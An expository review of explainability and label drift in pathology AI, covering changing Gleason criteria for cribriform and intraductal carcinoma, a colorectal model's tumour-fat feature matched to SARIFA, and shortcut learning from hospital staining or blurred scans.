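Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders show how a continuous score limits the effect of a disputed finding. In their example, a biopsy is 96% pattern 3, and the other 4% consists of poorly formed cords with few lumina, which could be pattern 4 or 5. If the cords are read as pattern 4, the grade is 3+4=7, and the patient may qualify for surveillance. If they are read as pattern 5, the grade is 3+5=8, a high-risk cancer that needs treatment. The two readings score 4 and 14 on the IQ-Gleason scale. But treatment guidelines use Grade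 Groups, so for now a continuous score can only supplement the grade.

### Criteria that change after training

A model learns the criteria that pathologists used when they labelled its training slides. For cribriform glands and intraductal carcinoma, those criteria have changed repeatedly:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Most cribriform glands become pattern 4, but some small ones can still be pattern 3 |
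| 2014 | The small cribriform glands and all glomeruloid glands become pattern 4 |
| 2019 | ISUP asks pathologists to report cribriform glands; it disagrees with the Genitourinary Pathology Society (GUPS) about grading intraductal carcinoma |
| 2021 | ISUP publishes a detailed definition of "cribriform" |
| 2022 | The World Health Organization also asks for cribriform glands in every report |
| 2025 | ISUP and GUPS agree on how to grade intraductal carcinoma |

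In intraductal carcinoma, cancer cells fill existing ducts, and at least part of the ducts' outer layer of basal cells survives. A biopsy with 90% pattern 3 and 10% cribriform-looking intraductal carcinoma would have scored 3+4=7 (Grade Group 2) under the 2019 ISUP rules, but 3+3=6 (Grade Group 1), with a comment about the intraductal part, under the GUPS rules of the same year.

The two societies settled the matter in December 2025. *The Genitourinary Pathology Society and International Society of Urological Pathology Joint Expert Consultation Recommendations* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds of voting by 30 pathologists, who agreed to include intraductal carcinoma in the grade when invasive cancer is also present. The example is therefore now Grade Group 2. For biopsies like this one, where the invasive cancer is all pattern 3, 21 of the 30 voted to include it, just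 above the required 67%. The panel would leave intraductal carcinoma out of the grade if it lies clearly apart from the invasive cancer, for instance on the other side of the prostate.

When grading rules change, a model that goes straight from pixels to grades needs new training labels, which take work to produce. *Long‐term outcomes of cribriform‐positive and cribriform‐negative prostate cancer treated with radical prostatectomy* (2026) is a long-term study of men in the British ProtecT trial. The original reports used the 2005 rules, so two specialists had to regrade the available tissue under the 2019 rules, with a third to resolve disagreements.

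A model that bases its grade on findings is easier to update, because the developer can often leave the image network alone and edit the rule that links findings to patterns. Some researchers have already proposed another such change, called cGrade, which lowers the Grade Group by one if a tumour has no cribriform glands but leaves Grade Group 1 as it is. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders report that cGrade predicts metastasis-free survival better than the current groups. If pathologists adopted it, a program that already detects cribriform glands would need only one more rule.

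Editing the rule works only if the software has labels for the distinctions the new rule makes. GleasonXAI has no label for intraductal carcinoma, and would presumably label it as cribriform glands or solid groups of tumour cells. Under the 2025 rules, this would usually give the right Gleason pattern, because pathologists now grade intraductal carcinoma by its appearance. But the software could not add the comment that Shah and colleagues require, or exclude from the grade any intraductal carcinoma that lies apart from the invasive cancer. A pathologist who relied on the software's list of findings could therefore miss one that affects treatment, since 28 of the 30 pathologists thought surveillance inappropriate for a man with pattern 3 and intraductal carcinoma.

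Adding the label might not help much either. Flattened tumour cells can look like basal cells, and real basal cells can be missing from a slice, so pathologists sometimes need a special stain to tell intraductal from invasive cancer. A model that receives only the ordinary stain lacks the information the special stain would provide. *Finding Holes* avoids the problem by counting both kinds as cribriform, which fits the common practice of reporting them together.

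Developers can prepare for changes in clinical criteria by storing outlines of the relevant areas instead of yes-or-no answers. For example, researchers disagree about whether a "large" cribriform area is one with more than 12 lumina, one with a diameter above 0.25 mm, or one twice the size of neighbouring benign glands. With an outline, software can apply either of the last two definitions, or a new one, without anyone relabelling the slides.

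Plain descriptions also last longer than specialist terms. The vocabulary for GleasonXAI originally included "hypernephroid pattern", a term that pathologists now discourage. Mittmann and colleagues replaced it with a description of clear cells lying side by side around poorly formed lumina. Old and new reports will coexist for years, so software should display which version of the rules it applied. *Cribriform versus Intraductal* (2024) recommends that pathologists also state the version in their reports.

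### A finding that a model discovered

In the examples so far, the model's evidence has had a clinical name, even if experts dispute the name or its meaning. A model trained on patient outcomes instead of grades may use features that nobody has named. The best-documented example comes from colorectal cancer.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a model on slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, to predict who would die of colorectal cancer. In two further groups of 1,239 and 738 patients, it predicted five-year survival with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69. Information that doctors already record, including tumour stage, grade, age and sex, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores.

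To find out what made up the rest, they used a second network that places similar-looking images close together. They sorted patches of tissue into 200 clusters by appearance and measured how much of each cluster appeared in each patient's slides. The 200 clusters explained 73% of the variation in one group of patients and 80% in the other. Ten of the clusters explained about 60% on their own. Three pathologists reviewed sample patches from those ten and described them.

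The researchers gave the name "tumour adipose feature" to a cluster of patches showing small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells next to fat. These patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster and 1.03 for patches with cancer in small vessels, a warning sign that pathologists already look for. The amount of the feature on a patient's slides predicted survival almost as well as the whole model did, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with 0.68 for the model.

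People could learn to recognise the feature. Five participants sorted 200 patches by whether they contained it. The two pathologists got 87% and 90.5% right, and the three non-pathologists got 90% to 95.5%. In a later study, pathologists scored the feature on slides from other patients, and their scores also separated patients with better survival from those with worse survival.

Pathologists in Augsburg had independently described something very similar, which they called SARIFA (Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas). A cancer is SARIFA-positive if at least one tumour gland or five tumour cells touch fat cells directly at the tumour's edge, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. The Augsburg team and some of the model's developers compared the two in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024).

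All 25 of the most typical patches of the model's feature met the definition of SARIFA, as did 117 of all 175 published patches with the feature (67%). None of 125 patches without the feature met it. In many of the 58 patches that had the feature but did not meet the definition, a little tissue separated the tumour from the fat. A few had no tumour next to fat, only inflammation or clusters of nerve cells that resembled cancer. "Tumour next to fat" therefore describes the feature's most typical patches well but is less reliable for the others.

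The human definition may be better than the model's. Reitsam and colleagues found the model's feature in about a third of 138 cancers without direct contact, but they found no significant link between the feature and survival among the 138. With so few patients, though, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

The evidence for direct contact as a prognostic sign has since grown. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven cohorts with 5,932 patients in a meta-analysis. After adjustment for factors such as stage, patients with direct contact died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of patients without it (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). Observers agreed with a kappa of 0.77 or higher, well above the specialists' figures for cribriform glands. All of the studies were retrospective, and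 two of the paper's authors helped to develop SARIFA.

Other models also seem to detect contact between tumour and fat. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 patients, direct contact was more common in patients a model had rated as high risk.

The best available way to handle model evidence that has no clinical name is to find the feature, define it in words, and have people test the definition on new patients. In this case that took years, and it worked partly because the feature was so distinctive, which many clusters may not be. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors in colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2023) describes a related cluster of inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells, and notes that no precise definition may fit every patch in such a cluster.

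### Prostate models trained on outcome

The ArteraAI Prostate Test poses the same problem. Its developers trained it on the outcomes of men in randomised trials, so it does not necessarily rely on Gleason findings. A display that attributed a high-risk result to "cribriform glands" could be right, but someone would have to show how much that finding contributed to the result.

The developers could start with the first step of the Graz analysis, calculating how well Gleason patterns, cribriform status and PSA together explain the variation in the test's scores. If these findings explained 18% of it, as the known features did in colorectal cancer, a list of findings would leave out most of what the score reflects. The share may well be higher, since cribriform status predicted metastasis so well in the Dutch study. Even a high share would show only that the findings and the score are correlated,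 not that the test uses the findings.

Software can report measurements where no clinical term fits. Takagi, Takeyama and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantification-based explainable artificial intelligence for deep learning decisions* for a model that distinguishes liver cancer from other liver tissue. They clustered the model's embeddings, kept the clusters that contributed to its decisions, and described each one by features such as the size of the nuclei, their chromatin density and how irregular their shape is. A pathologist can check whether nuclei are large, even without a rule that turns their size into a prognosis. There is little evidence that this helps, because only one pathologist evaluated the explanations.

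### Shortcuts behind respectable names

Translating a model's evidence into clinical terms is risky if the evidence isn't clinical. In 2021, Frederick Howard and colleagues showed that a network could identify which of many hospitals a slide in The Cancer Genome Atlas came from, even after standard colour correction. Because the hospitals had different mixes of patients, these hospital-specific differences in the slides made models look better at predicting survival, mutations and tumour stage than they were.

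An explanation limited to clinical terms can present a difference in staining between hospitals as a clinical finding. In an invented example, hospitals A and B each supply 100 slides. Hospital A stains its slides darker, and 40 of them contain cribriform glands, compared with 10 at hospital B. A model that responds only to colour rates every slide from A as high-risk and every slide from B as low-risk. It therefore rates 80% of the cribriform slides as high-risk (40 of 50), but only 40% of the others (60 of 150). A program that looks for the clinical term most closely associated with the model's score would report "cribriform glands".

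Comparing slides within each hospital shows that the model's ratings follow the hospital rather than the presence of cribriform glands. The model rates every slide from hospital A as high-risk, with or without these glands, and rates none from hospital B as high-risk. Developers can also keep each hospital's slides entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so that recognising the hospital doesn't help on the test.

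The colorectal study may contain a real example. One of the ten clusters that best explained the model's scores was linked to lower risk, and the pathologists' description of it begins "Out of focus regions; predominantly low-grade tumor with tubule formation". The tumour's appearance is a valid reason for a low score, but blur is a fault in the scan. The cluster analysis can't show which the model responded to. The sharp patches in another low-grade cluster had almost the same average score, which suggests the model responded to the tissue. Blurring some sharp patches and checking whether the risk score falls would test this directly.

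The pathologists noticed the blur because they were free to describe whatever they saw. A program with a fixed list of findings would have reported only the tubules. Developers can reduce the risk of missing such flaws by adding terms such as "out of focus", "dark stain", "folded tissue" and "pen mark" to the vocabulary. A method such as SCOPE, which describes a slide with as few terms as possible, would then select from both these and the clinical terms to account for the model's output.

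The later history of the tumour adipose feature suggests a stronger safeguard, which is to have pathologists elsewhere test a feature by eye. Wulczyn and colleagues took all their slides from one institute in Graz and scanned them on one type of scanner, so their validation could have missed a shortcut tied to either. Pathologists in several countries have since found that direct contact between tumour and fat predicts survival. They judged this contact by eye from a written definition, so a quirk of the original scanner can't explain their results.

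The same label can also mean different things at different hospitals. The cribriform detector in *Finding Holes* agreed well with the reference pathologists (kappa 0.81) at the laboratories that supplied its training slides, or on the scanners used there. At three outside laboratories, kappa fell to 0.55. The worst result came from a Japanese hospital, where the detector found all 28 slides with cribriform glands but also labelled about 23 of the 45 others as cribriform, so almost half of its cribriform labels there were wrong.

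The false alarms on the Japanese slides may have come from the stain, the scanner, or a difference in what the reference pathologists counted as cribriform, since no one person labeled every cohort. The detector still ranked these slides well, with an AUC of 0.92, so its scores were probably too high for all of them. A hospital could label some of its own slides and raise the threshold until false alarms became rare. But if the pathologists' definitions differed, the new threshold would only fit the software to the local definition, and "cribriform" would mean something different in each hospital.
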